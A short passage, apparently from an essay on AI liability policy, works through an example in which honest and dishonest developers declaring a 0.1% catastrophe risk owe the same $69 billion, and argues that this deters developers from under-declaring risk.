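An honest developer that declared 0.1% and had bad luck would therefore owe $69 billion, the same as a liar that declared the same number. But when they filed, the honest developer's expected liability was $69 million, while that of a liar that believed its risk was 2% was about $1.4 billion. This difference deters lying before any accident or trial, although charging both the same amount may seem unfair after a catastrophe.
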